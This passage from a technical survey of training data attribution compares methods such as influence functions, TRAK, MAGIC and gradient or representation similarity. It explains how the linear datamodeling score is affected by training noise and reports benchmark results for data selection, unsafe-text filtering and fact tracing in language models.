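where $\theta$ stands for the trained model's parameters, $L_i$ for its loss on training example $i$, and $H$ for the Hessian of the training loss. The other methods in these tests approximate this formula or replace it:

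- EK-FAC keeps the formula but replaces the Hessian, which is far too large to store for most neural networks, with a compact approximation.
- TracIn drops the Hessian. It multiplies the two gradients at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate.
- TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's own gradients, compressed by a random projection. It then applies a standard formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.
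- SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced it, used six checkpoints.
- MAGIC works backwards through every step of training and computes exactly how fast the output changes with the weight of each training example.

Influence function theory assumes that the model is at the single minimum of a convex loss. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty meets this assumption, but neural networks do not. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that in neural networks the formula often matches leave-one-out retraining poorly, but matches another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, much better. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*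 (2023), this function gives the result of raising or lowering the loss on one training example while penalising changes to the network's parameters and predictions. Scores with a low leave-one-out correlation may therefore be accurate about a small adjustment to the existing network, but still be of little use to someone who plans to retrain it.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) separates TRAK's errors by source. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error but still distinguishes highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Compressing the gradients too much can prevent TRAK from reliably finding the influential examples. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

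### The *dattri* results of 2024

Deng and colleagues ran both tests on the methods in their library, using 50 random halves of the training set for the LDS. Influence functions did well on logistic regression, as the theory predicts. On a small neural network, no method had a good leave-one-out correlation. On larger models for images, audio and text, only TRAK, averaged over several trained networks, had an LDS clearly better than trivial.

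These results are weak evidence that the other methods fail on neural networks. Removing one training example has an effect so small that random differences between training runs can hide it, and then even perfect scores would correlate poorly with the measured effects. With 50 subsets, the correlation for one test example also has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{49}=0.14$ when the true correlation is zero. Averaging over test examples reduces this error, but less than independent measurements would, because all the test examples share the same 50 subsets.

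### Following one training run

Random training puts a limit on every method. If two runs on the same data give different outputs, no function of the data can predict both. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(S)$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(S)-\mathbb E[f(S)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[f(S)]$$

A better method can reduce only the first part, because the variance is the same for all methods. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore remove the variance by fixing the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice. Their test then measures how one specific model would have turned out with different data. An LDS based on fresh random runs instead measures the average result of the training procedure. As Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under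 Limited Access Constraints*, such an LDS can't evaluate scores for one particular trained model.

MAGIC gives each training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the original run, and predicts the output for other weights from the derivatives:

$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1)$$

Removing an example sets its weight to 0. To compute the derivatives, MAGIC starts from the final parameters, reloads the earlier states of the training run in reverse order, and adds up each example's effect across the steps.

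A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows how this works. It starts at 0 and takes two steps, each of which moves $\theta$ halfway to the target of one training example, scaled by that example's weight. If the targets are 4 and then 2, the first step moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2 and the second leaves it there. With general weights, the final value is

$$\theta=2w_1+w_2-w_1w_2$$

At $w_1=w_2=1$, the derivatives are 1 for the first example and 0 for the second. The formula correctly predicts $\theta=1$ without the first example and $\theta=2$ without the second. Without both, it predicts $\theta=1$, but the true value is 0, because removing the second example changes $\theta$ only when the first is already gone.

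In real networks, too, the predictions get worse as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9 image networks on CIFAR-10, leaving out a different random 1% of the training images each time. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's LDS was lower when they left out 20% of the data. Its predictions were also roughly the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude. The LDS does not reflect this difference because it uses only ranks.

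The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC. A method that perfectly estimated each example's average effect over many runs would still make errors about the particular run being tested. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that perfect predictions for single runs could be averaged over enough runs to predict the average effect perfectly, while the reverse isn't true. That makes MAGIC's task harder in principle, but MAGIC is also the only method in the comparison that uses every step of the run.

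The method takes as much computation as three to five training runs for each test example, so scoring the training set separately for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 runs. It also requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that small changes in the weights change the derivatives only a little. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and attribute only what happens afterwards, but this leaves the influence of the earliest data unmeasured.

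### Current figures for a language model

Bergson is an open-source library that includes the first public versions of MAGIC and SOURCE. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and scored the training data for 50 test passages. They then retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data. The table gives the average LDS with 95% confidence intervals. The compute figures, in training runs, are general figures from EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation*. TrackStar is a variant of the influence function that compresses and rescales the gradients to handle very large training sets.

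| Method | LDS | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 3–5 runs |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 1–2 runs |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 1–2 runs |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlations were similar. Squaring them shows roughly how much of the variation in retrained outputs each method accounts for after rescaling: 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar.

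Methods that track the training run more closely rank higher. MAGIC uses every step, SOURCE uses a few checkpoints, and EK-FAC and TrackStar use only one. Bergson's training code can also remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which keeps the order of the data and the make-up of each batch unchanged. MAGIC's derivatives describe exactly this change. EleutherAI therefore promises correlations above 0.9 only "in well-behaved settings".

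The figures don't apply to other versions of the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, but their LDS for EK-FAC was 0.464 instead of 0.257. They averaged the scores over ten trained models and the outputs over five retrainings per subset, and they used different training settings. Their subsets contained half the data, while Quirke and colleagues don't state the share they left out. It isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed to the higher LDS.

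Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a much larger model, a language model with 7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens (short pieces of text), mostly about biology. They scored each token for its effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the 10% of tokens scored as most influential raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that the model depended on the high-scoring text. But random removal is an easy baseline, and a simple search for technical terms might also have beaten it.

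### How random training lowers the score

When each retraining uses new random choices, the measured output is the average output for that subset plus noise. Vary and colleagues calculate how much the noise lowers the correlation. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the average output across subsets, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between runs on the same subset, and $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ the noise-to-signal ratio. Averaging $R$ retrainings per subset reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise doesn't change the covariance with the predictions, but it does increase the variance of the outputs, so the Pearson correlation falls from its true value $\rho$ to

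$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Using more subsets makes the estimate of $\rho_R$ more precise but doesn't remove this error. The table applies the formula to a perfect predictor, with $\rho=1$, using the median noise-to-signal ratios that Vary and colleagues measured with half-size subsets. QNLI is a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them.

| Data and model | $\lambda$ | 1 retraining | 5 retrainings | 20 retrainings |
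|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score 0.24 with one retraining per subset, because of noise between training runs. For a given test example, this noise lowers every method's score by the same factor, so it hardly affects how methods rank on the same retrained models. It does affect comparisons between datasets and judgements of how far a method is from perfect. The language model and BERT were less noisy, probably because every run started from the same pretrained network, while the image networks started from random parameters.

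The problem is worse when less data is removed. If effects add up, the variance of the output is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the data left out, so it is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. With the same noise, the CIFAR-10 ratio would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and a perfect predictor would score about 0.11 with one retraining. An LDS of 0.96 with 1% removed is therefore possible only because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random choices.

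Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least twice on each subset. They estimate the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from the differences between runs on the same subset, then subtract the noise's share from the variance of the outputs. Suppose two-run averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and runs on the same subset have a variance of 3.4. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance, so noise accounts for 3.4/2 = 1.7 of the 2.7, which leaves 1.0 for the data. The correction raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to $0.30\times\sqrt{2.7/1.0}=0.49$.

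This correction makes better use of a fixed number of retrainings. Without it, researchers must choose between more runs per subset, which reduces the noise, and more subsets, which makes the correlation more precise. According to the paper's bounds, the error then shrinks with the cube root of the total number of retrainings, so halving it takes about eight times as many. With the correction, the error shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes about four times as many. On CIFAR-10, two corrected runs per subset had less bias than twenty uncorrected ones. Across the three datasets, using two runs to reconstruct the standard five-run LDS gave the same accuracy with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings.

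The scores can also be noisy, because they depend on which trained model the method uses. Averaging them over several models reduces this noise, just as averaging over retrainings does, which is consistent with the success of averaged TRAK in *dattri*. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large group of models to within 0.01 from two of its models, though TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five.

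Using few subsets causes a smaller error, because the Spearman correlation in a small sample is too low on average when the true correlation is positive. If the true value is 0.5, the paper's formula implies an average of about 0.41 with 4 subsets and 0.49 with 50. With a correction for this, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it. Using 4 subsets came within about 3% of the result for 300, but this test retrained 40 times per subset and averaged over 2,000 test images, so the 4 subsets required 160 trained models.

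### What a sum of scores leaves out

All of these corrections keep the assumption in the third step of the LDS that the effect of a subset is the sum of its members' scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can hide correct knowledge of the data. In its example, there are four groups of training examples, and the model answers a question correctly only if its training data includes group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so any two groups sum to 1/2, whether or not training on them lets the model answer correctly.

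| Groups included | Sum of Shapley values | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0.5 | No |

The Shapley values are exact, but they give every subset the same prediction, so the subsets have no predicted order and the LDS is undefined. A datamodel that contained the actual rule would predict every outcome correctly, but it would lose this advantage if it were reduced to one score per group. This loss of information also explains why the highest-valued examples need not form the best training set.

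Tensor network datamodels keep the joint effects. In their simplest form, they predict the outcome as a sum of a few products, with one factor for each group:

$$\hat v(S)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}a_{ki}\Big)\Big(\prod_{i\notin S}b_{ki}\Big)$$

In product $k$, group $i$ contributes the factor $a_{ki}$ if the training data $S$ includes the group and $b_{ki}$ if not. Multiplying the factors lets the effect of one group depend on any number of others, while the number of parameters grows only with the number of groups times the number of products, $K$. The rule in the example needs at most four products.

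Heidari and colleagues tested several datamodels on a reasoning task in which the model must apply three relations in turn, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Training groups that teach the same relation can replace one another, while groups that teach different relations are useful only together. The table gives the results for eight groups, with datamodels fitted to the outcomes of retraining on 128 subsets. Both columns show rank correlations with the outcomes of retraining on other subsets, one using the sum of the datamodel's Shapley values, as in the LDS, and the other using the datamodel's own predictions.

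| Datamodel | Summed scores (LDS) | Direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| With terms for pairs of groups | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| RBF, a standard flexible regression | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train, a chain-shaped tensor network | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The four methods have almost the same LDS, but three of them predict retrained models about twice as well as the linear one. Adding terms for pairs was enough to gain this advantage here, so it is not specific to tensor networks. The advantage became clearer with 24 groups, when Heidari and colleagues removed all the groups that taught one relation and compared the predicted change with the actual one. The typical error was 2.74 for the linear datamodel, 2.13 with terms for pairs, and 1.40 for the tensor train.

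They designed this task to have strong joint effects, so it shows that the LDS can miss such effects but doesn't measure how often this happens. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on documents linking sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation between new subsets and a single tensor network explained 67%, so most of the variation that either could predict was additive. Better predictions didn't always lead to better choices of data. In the 24-group task, with 1,024 retrained subsets, the tensor train's top recommendation covered all the necessary relations for eight of ten questions, while the RBF regression's covered them for all ten.

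## Tests for language models

Retraining a large language model even once takes a lot of computation, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) usually requires a hundred or more retrained models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on two passes through 160 billion tokens of web text. At about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the training took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations. An LDS based on 100 such models, each trained without a small share of the text, would take about 100 times as many.

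Researchers can retrain fairly large models if they use very little data. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained models with up to 7 billion parameters, leaving out one training sequence at a time. They used only 512 sequences of 128 tokens, made 16 updates to an already trained model, and tested 50 removals. On GPT-2, the scores from one method had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, and those from MAGIC had a correlation of 0.833. Scores can therefore be accurate over a short period of training, but these results are weak evidence about a full training run.

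Most tests for language models avoid repeated retraining. Experimenters plant examples in a small fine-tuning set and check whether those examples can be found from their scores, or they briefly train a saved copy of the model on data selected using the scores. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark that uses both approaches for three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out unsafe text, and tracing facts. Each task has a reference set of the outputs or examples for which a method scores the training data.

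The benchmark includes several gradient methods, such as Grad-Dot and Grad-Sim (another name for the cosine method Grad-Cos). LESS is a version of Grad-Sim that also adjusts the gradients for how the optimiser scales its updates. MATES trains a small language model to predict how much one training step on an example would improve results on the reference set.

Jiao and colleagues compare these with methods that do not try to estimate the effect of training. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Representation similarity, or Rep-Sim, compares the lists of numbers that the model's last layer produces for the final token of each text.

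### Selecting training data

For the pretraining test, Jiao and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web pages and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. They then trained each saved copy for another 200 steps on about 100,000 texts selected from a pool of a million. The reference set was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives average accuracy on seven other tests, mostly of science knowledge and common sense. The last column gives the total computation relative to random selection.

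| Selection method | Accuracy from 10,000 steps | Accuracy from 30,000 steps | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Rep-Sim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Grad-Sim | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

The classifier rates how educational a web page is, using no information about the model or the reference set. At 10,000 steps its result was indistinguishable from that of MATES, the best attribution method, because repeating a run with a different random seed changes the average by up to 0.1. At 30,000 steps it did better than every attribution method.

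All the methods beat random selection, but by about one point or less. Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores to make the selections more varied. They report each method's best result from up to four noise levels, so part of the gain may come from tuning. At some levels, attribution methods did worse than random selection.

More accurate scores would probably not have helped much. Jiao and colleagues also selected texts by their measured effect, which they found by training on each text for one step and checking the change on LAMBADA. This raised accuracy at 30,000 steps to 50.36, still below the classifier's. A likely reason is that the texts that help with LAMBADA are not necessarily the ones that help with the seven tests. The classifier favours educational pages, and its best results at 30,000 steps included three sets of school science questions.

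The fine-tuning test has a clearer target, because the reference examples come from the same benchmark that measures the result. Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction-response pairs, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them, and measured accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (reasoning). RDS+ is a variant of Rep-Sim that averages over all the tokens in a text.

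| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Rep-Sim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| Grad-Sim | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests, despite using the most compute. Many of the differences are small, given that the three random runs varied by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each test. RDS+ on MMLU is the only clear improvement over random selection. LESS may also have been at a disadvantage, because Jiao and colleagues used gradients from one saved copy of the model to keep compute equal, while the original method combined gradients from three.

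An earlier study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), had similar results. On two of three datasets, models fine-tuned on data selected by representation similarity did better than models fine-tuned on data selected by influence functions. On the third, they did about equally well.

### Filtering unsafe text

For the second task, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless conversations mixed with unsafe ones from one of three collections (97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench). The reference set was another 10 to 30 unsafe examples from the same collection. In a harder version, the training data also included 66 to 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal.

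The result is again the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision. If the only two unsafe examples rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 because less than 1% of the training data is unsafe.

The table shows the averages over the three collections. The attribution methods and Rep-Sim used Llama 3.1 8B. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are language models trained specifically to recognise unsafe text.

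| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Rep-Sim was almost perfect until the training data included refusals. To gauge how much of its success came from style and topic, we can compare it with a method that ranks the unsafe examples and the refusals above all other data, but in random order. That method's precision would be about 97/(97 + 66) = 0.60 on ToxicChat, 0.35 on XSTest-response and 0.41 on JailbreakBench.

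Rep-Sim scored 0.602, 0.638 and 0.514. On ToxicChat it did no better than a method that ignores whether the answer is harmful, but it did somewhat better on the other two. EK-FAC's score on a smaller model, Pythia-1b, fell from 1.000 to 0.373 on JailbreakBench, below the 0.41 for style alone.

WildGuard hardly changed because it had learned from many labelled examples to judge the harm itself. However, it isn't better in every case, since it scored 0.551 on ToxicChat with refusals, less than Rep-Sim.

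The attribution scores also depended on what the reference set contained. In the main test, it held unsafe responses from the collections. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe responses that Pythia-1b itself had written, LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response, which is no better than chance. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. The drop matters in practice because someone investigating a harmful output would naturally start from that output. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) also found that detection results change with the output quantity that a method attributes.

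To check whether the detected examples had made the models unsafe, Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 most suspicious examples and retrained the models. They used the version without refusals. GPT-4o then rated the harmfulness of the retrained models' responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses from Llama 3.1 8B that received a 5.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
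|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe examples included | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30 removed by Rep-Sim | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Top 30 removed by WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Top 30 removed by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Rep-Sim was far better than LESS at finding unsafe examples, yet removing the examples that LESS ranked highest made the model safer. This may be because some unsafe examples affect the model much more than others. LESS may also have removed harmless examples that encouraged the model to comply with any request.

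The individual figures are noisy. Removing Rep-Sim's top 30 examples for JailbreakBench seems to have made the model less safe, even though almost all of them must have been unsafe. Removing the top 30 from LESS for ToxicChat left the model safer than one trained without any unsafe examples. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 10 prompts for XSTest-response and 30 for each of the others, with five answers per prompt. The reference sets are the same sizes, so the test prompts may be the ones the methods used for scoring. Still, LESS gave the lowest rate of harmful responses for all three collections on each of three models, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck alone.

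### Tracing altered facts

In earlier tests of fact tracing, methods had to find training texts that state a given fact. These texts usually contain the same names as the question, so a word search can find them without any information about the model. Jiao and colleagues reduced the advantage of word search by teaching models false facts.

In one test, researchers chose 20 pairs of answers, such as "Italy" and "Canada", and replaced one with the other in half of the relevant training examples. One altered example gave Canada as the country where caciocavallo cheese was created. After training, a model might also answer "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, although no training example had said so. The attribution method must trace this new error to the altered examples, such as the one about cheese, which has the same answer as the Ferrero question but a different subject.

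The altered examples as a group caused the errors. When trained with them, Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer to 43.6% of the held-out questions, compared with 1.9% without this training data. The reference set contained only questions to which the model gave the altered answer in all five attempts.

Recall@50 is the share of the relevant altered examples that appear in the top 50. Each pair has about 62 such examples on average, so a perfect ranking would score about 0.8 for a typical pair. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the first relevant example ranks. A question contributes 1 if that example is first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The last column of the table gives the results of a check in which Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each pair and retrained the model. All figures are for the 8B model.

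| Method | Recall@50 | MRR | Altered answers after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Rep-Sim | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Grad-Sim | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |

Grad-Sim and Rep-Sim found altered examples almost equally well, but removing those that Grad-Sim ranked highest nearly eliminated the errors, while removing those that Rep-Sim ranked highest left a fifth. Recall counts all the altered examples equally, so it can't show which ones matter most to the model. Grad-Sim's advantage after retraining was also large on Llama 3.2 1B (10.2% against 28.3%) but negligible on Pythia-1b (12.7% against 13.3%). The gradient methods had a clearer lead in recall on Pythia-1b, where LESS reached 0.500 and Rep-Sim 0.376.

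The check doesn't include removing ten random altered examples as a comparison. Some of the errors would probably have disappeared anyway, because the reference set contained only questions that the original model always got wrong. True and altered examples were also about equally common, so removing any ten altered ones could leave the true ones in the majority. These problems affect every method, however, and don't explain the differences between them.

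Cosine similarity clearly beats the plain dot product here, where it compares the gradients of different examples. Jiao and colleagues found the same advantage in the unsafe-text task. Cosine similarity divides by the gradients' lengths, which prevents a few examples with very large gradients from ranking high for every question. It is useless for self-influence, because comparing each gradient with itself gives every example the same score.

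### Supporting an answer and causing it

A document supports an answer if it contains evidence for that answer, and causes the answer if training on the document made the model respond that way. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. The altered facts show how the two can differ. A false statement about cheese is not evidence of where Pietro Ferrero died, but it helped cause the model's answer.

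Jiao and colleagues also ran FTRACE, an older kind of fact-tracing test in which the correct training examples are those that state the fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 found 86.6% of these examples in its top 50, while LESS found only 3.6%. But when they removed each method's ten highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, it answered 39.3% of the questions correctly without BM25's examples and 29.3% without LESS's. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. A method can therefore find almost none of the text that states a fact and still find text that the model's answer depends on.

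Chang and colleagues measured the same difference at a much larger scale, using 5,415 facts. In one experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and in the other, they searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data. Full retraining was infeasible, so they used a *tail-patch* test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change for each method's top ten texts. Gecko is a model that compares texts by meaning.

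| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | MRR, training data | Change in probability, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were better at finding texts that state a given fact, but the texts TrackStar retrieved changed the model more. They had a larger effect than even sentences known to state the fact.

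Many of the influential texts make an answer more likely without giving evidence for it. For example, when the model wrongly named English as the language of "Présent", one of TrackStar's top results was a web page repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Other texts mentioned only one of the names in the question. Chang and colleagues found that influential texts more often state the fact as models become larger and train for longer, though some still did not in their largest model.

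The tail-patch test favours gradient methods. If $g_m$ is the gradient for the retrieved text and $g_q$ the gradient for the question and its answer, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss $L_q$ on the answer by approximately

$$L_q(\theta-\eta g_m)-L_q(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_q^{\top}g_m$$

Grad-Dot computes this product of gradients, and TrackStar uses a corrected version of it, so the test measures almost the same quantity that these methods estimate. It also measures the effect of training on a text again at the end, which may be small for a text from which the model learned a fact early on.

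Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse this procedure. They train the model both to raise and to lower the probability of a text it has generated, and measure how its loss on the training examples changes. This also works for open-ended writing, where there is no single fact to look for.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested for causes by retraining a model. They first trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names, such as Paris and France, that appear together in at least ten sentences. The model got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. They then deleted every sentence containing both names from any of those 660 facts, along with sentences containing just one of the names if it was fairly rare, and trained a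 new model.

The new model got only 261 of the 660 facts wrong, so it still answered about 400 correctly without the text that most directly supported them. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice, and the deletion could have missed passages with unusual spellings of names. But the result suggests that removing the supporting text often isn't enough to stop a model from answering correctly.

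Sindlinger and colleagues then traced the 261 lost facts with K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC. Among the ten sentences K-FAC ranked as most influential for each fact, only 19% contained both of the fact's names, while 66% contained one. This doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong, because the deleted text included many sentences with only one of the names, and some of those may have been real causes.

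The results for grammar varied more. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction that the researchers had removed. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30% for every method except BM25, which reached 100%. Many of the top-ten sentences without a reflexive were still related, such as "The boy hurt his knee".

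### Invented articles

Invented facts give experimenters more control, because a model can't have learned them before the experiment. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, created FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and their variants, and asked them five short questions about each article. Given a model's response, a method must find the article it came from.

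Li and colleagues made it harder for methods to rely on similar wording or topics. Some variants of an article paraphrase it and count as correct results. Others, called anti-documents, keep the topic, names and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answer, and count as wrong. The questions also come in five forms: plain, with words replaced according to a code, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, or phrased indirectly.

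Recall@10 here is the percentage of responses with at least one correct document in the top ten. The table gives averages over the nine models. The baseline is the best of eleven text-search methods, chosen separately for each model and form of question. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a second measure, which compares the model's internal activity when it reads a document with its activity when it reads the words of its response. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match responses with their source documents.

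| Form of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question form, but no method did well on indirect questions. ScoringModel had an advantage because it was trained on responses about 80% of the articles, including anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, before being tested on the other 20%. Its results are therefore most relevant to people who can create similar training pairs for their own documents.

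The main comparison includes no gradient methods and does not test whether removing articles changes the answers. FakeWiki treats the article a question came from as the correct result, whether or not that article caused the response. If a changed fact in an anti-document led a model to a wrong answer, the benchmark would still count the original article as correct and the anti-document as wrong. Li and colleagues warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused a response, and recommend using the scores to find documents for a person to inspect.

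### Repetition and diluted scores

Word search scores best on some fact-tracing tests but not on others, and the tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CATT that changes one property at a time, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that each return one fixed value, and on invented rules for sorting objects. They varied the number of documents that teach each fact, the number of facts, and whether there were distractors, which look like the test question but concern another function.

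A method's score is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that the method places in its top $N$. On the functions, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because every function has a unique name, so its success doesn't show that it would work on ordinary text.

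The test with fifty documents requires a method to find all of them, even if the model would have learned the fact from forty-nine. A method that perfectly estimated the effect of removing each document could therefore fail, for the same reason that two identical examples can both have a leave-one-out value of zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way methods combine the scores of individual tokens. A document may state the relevant fact in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text buries their scores. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

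$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}$$

where $L_{\text{NLO}}$ is the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. For a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth. The same factor helps self-influence to expose wrong labels, but in fact tracing it hides the tokens that the model has learned best.

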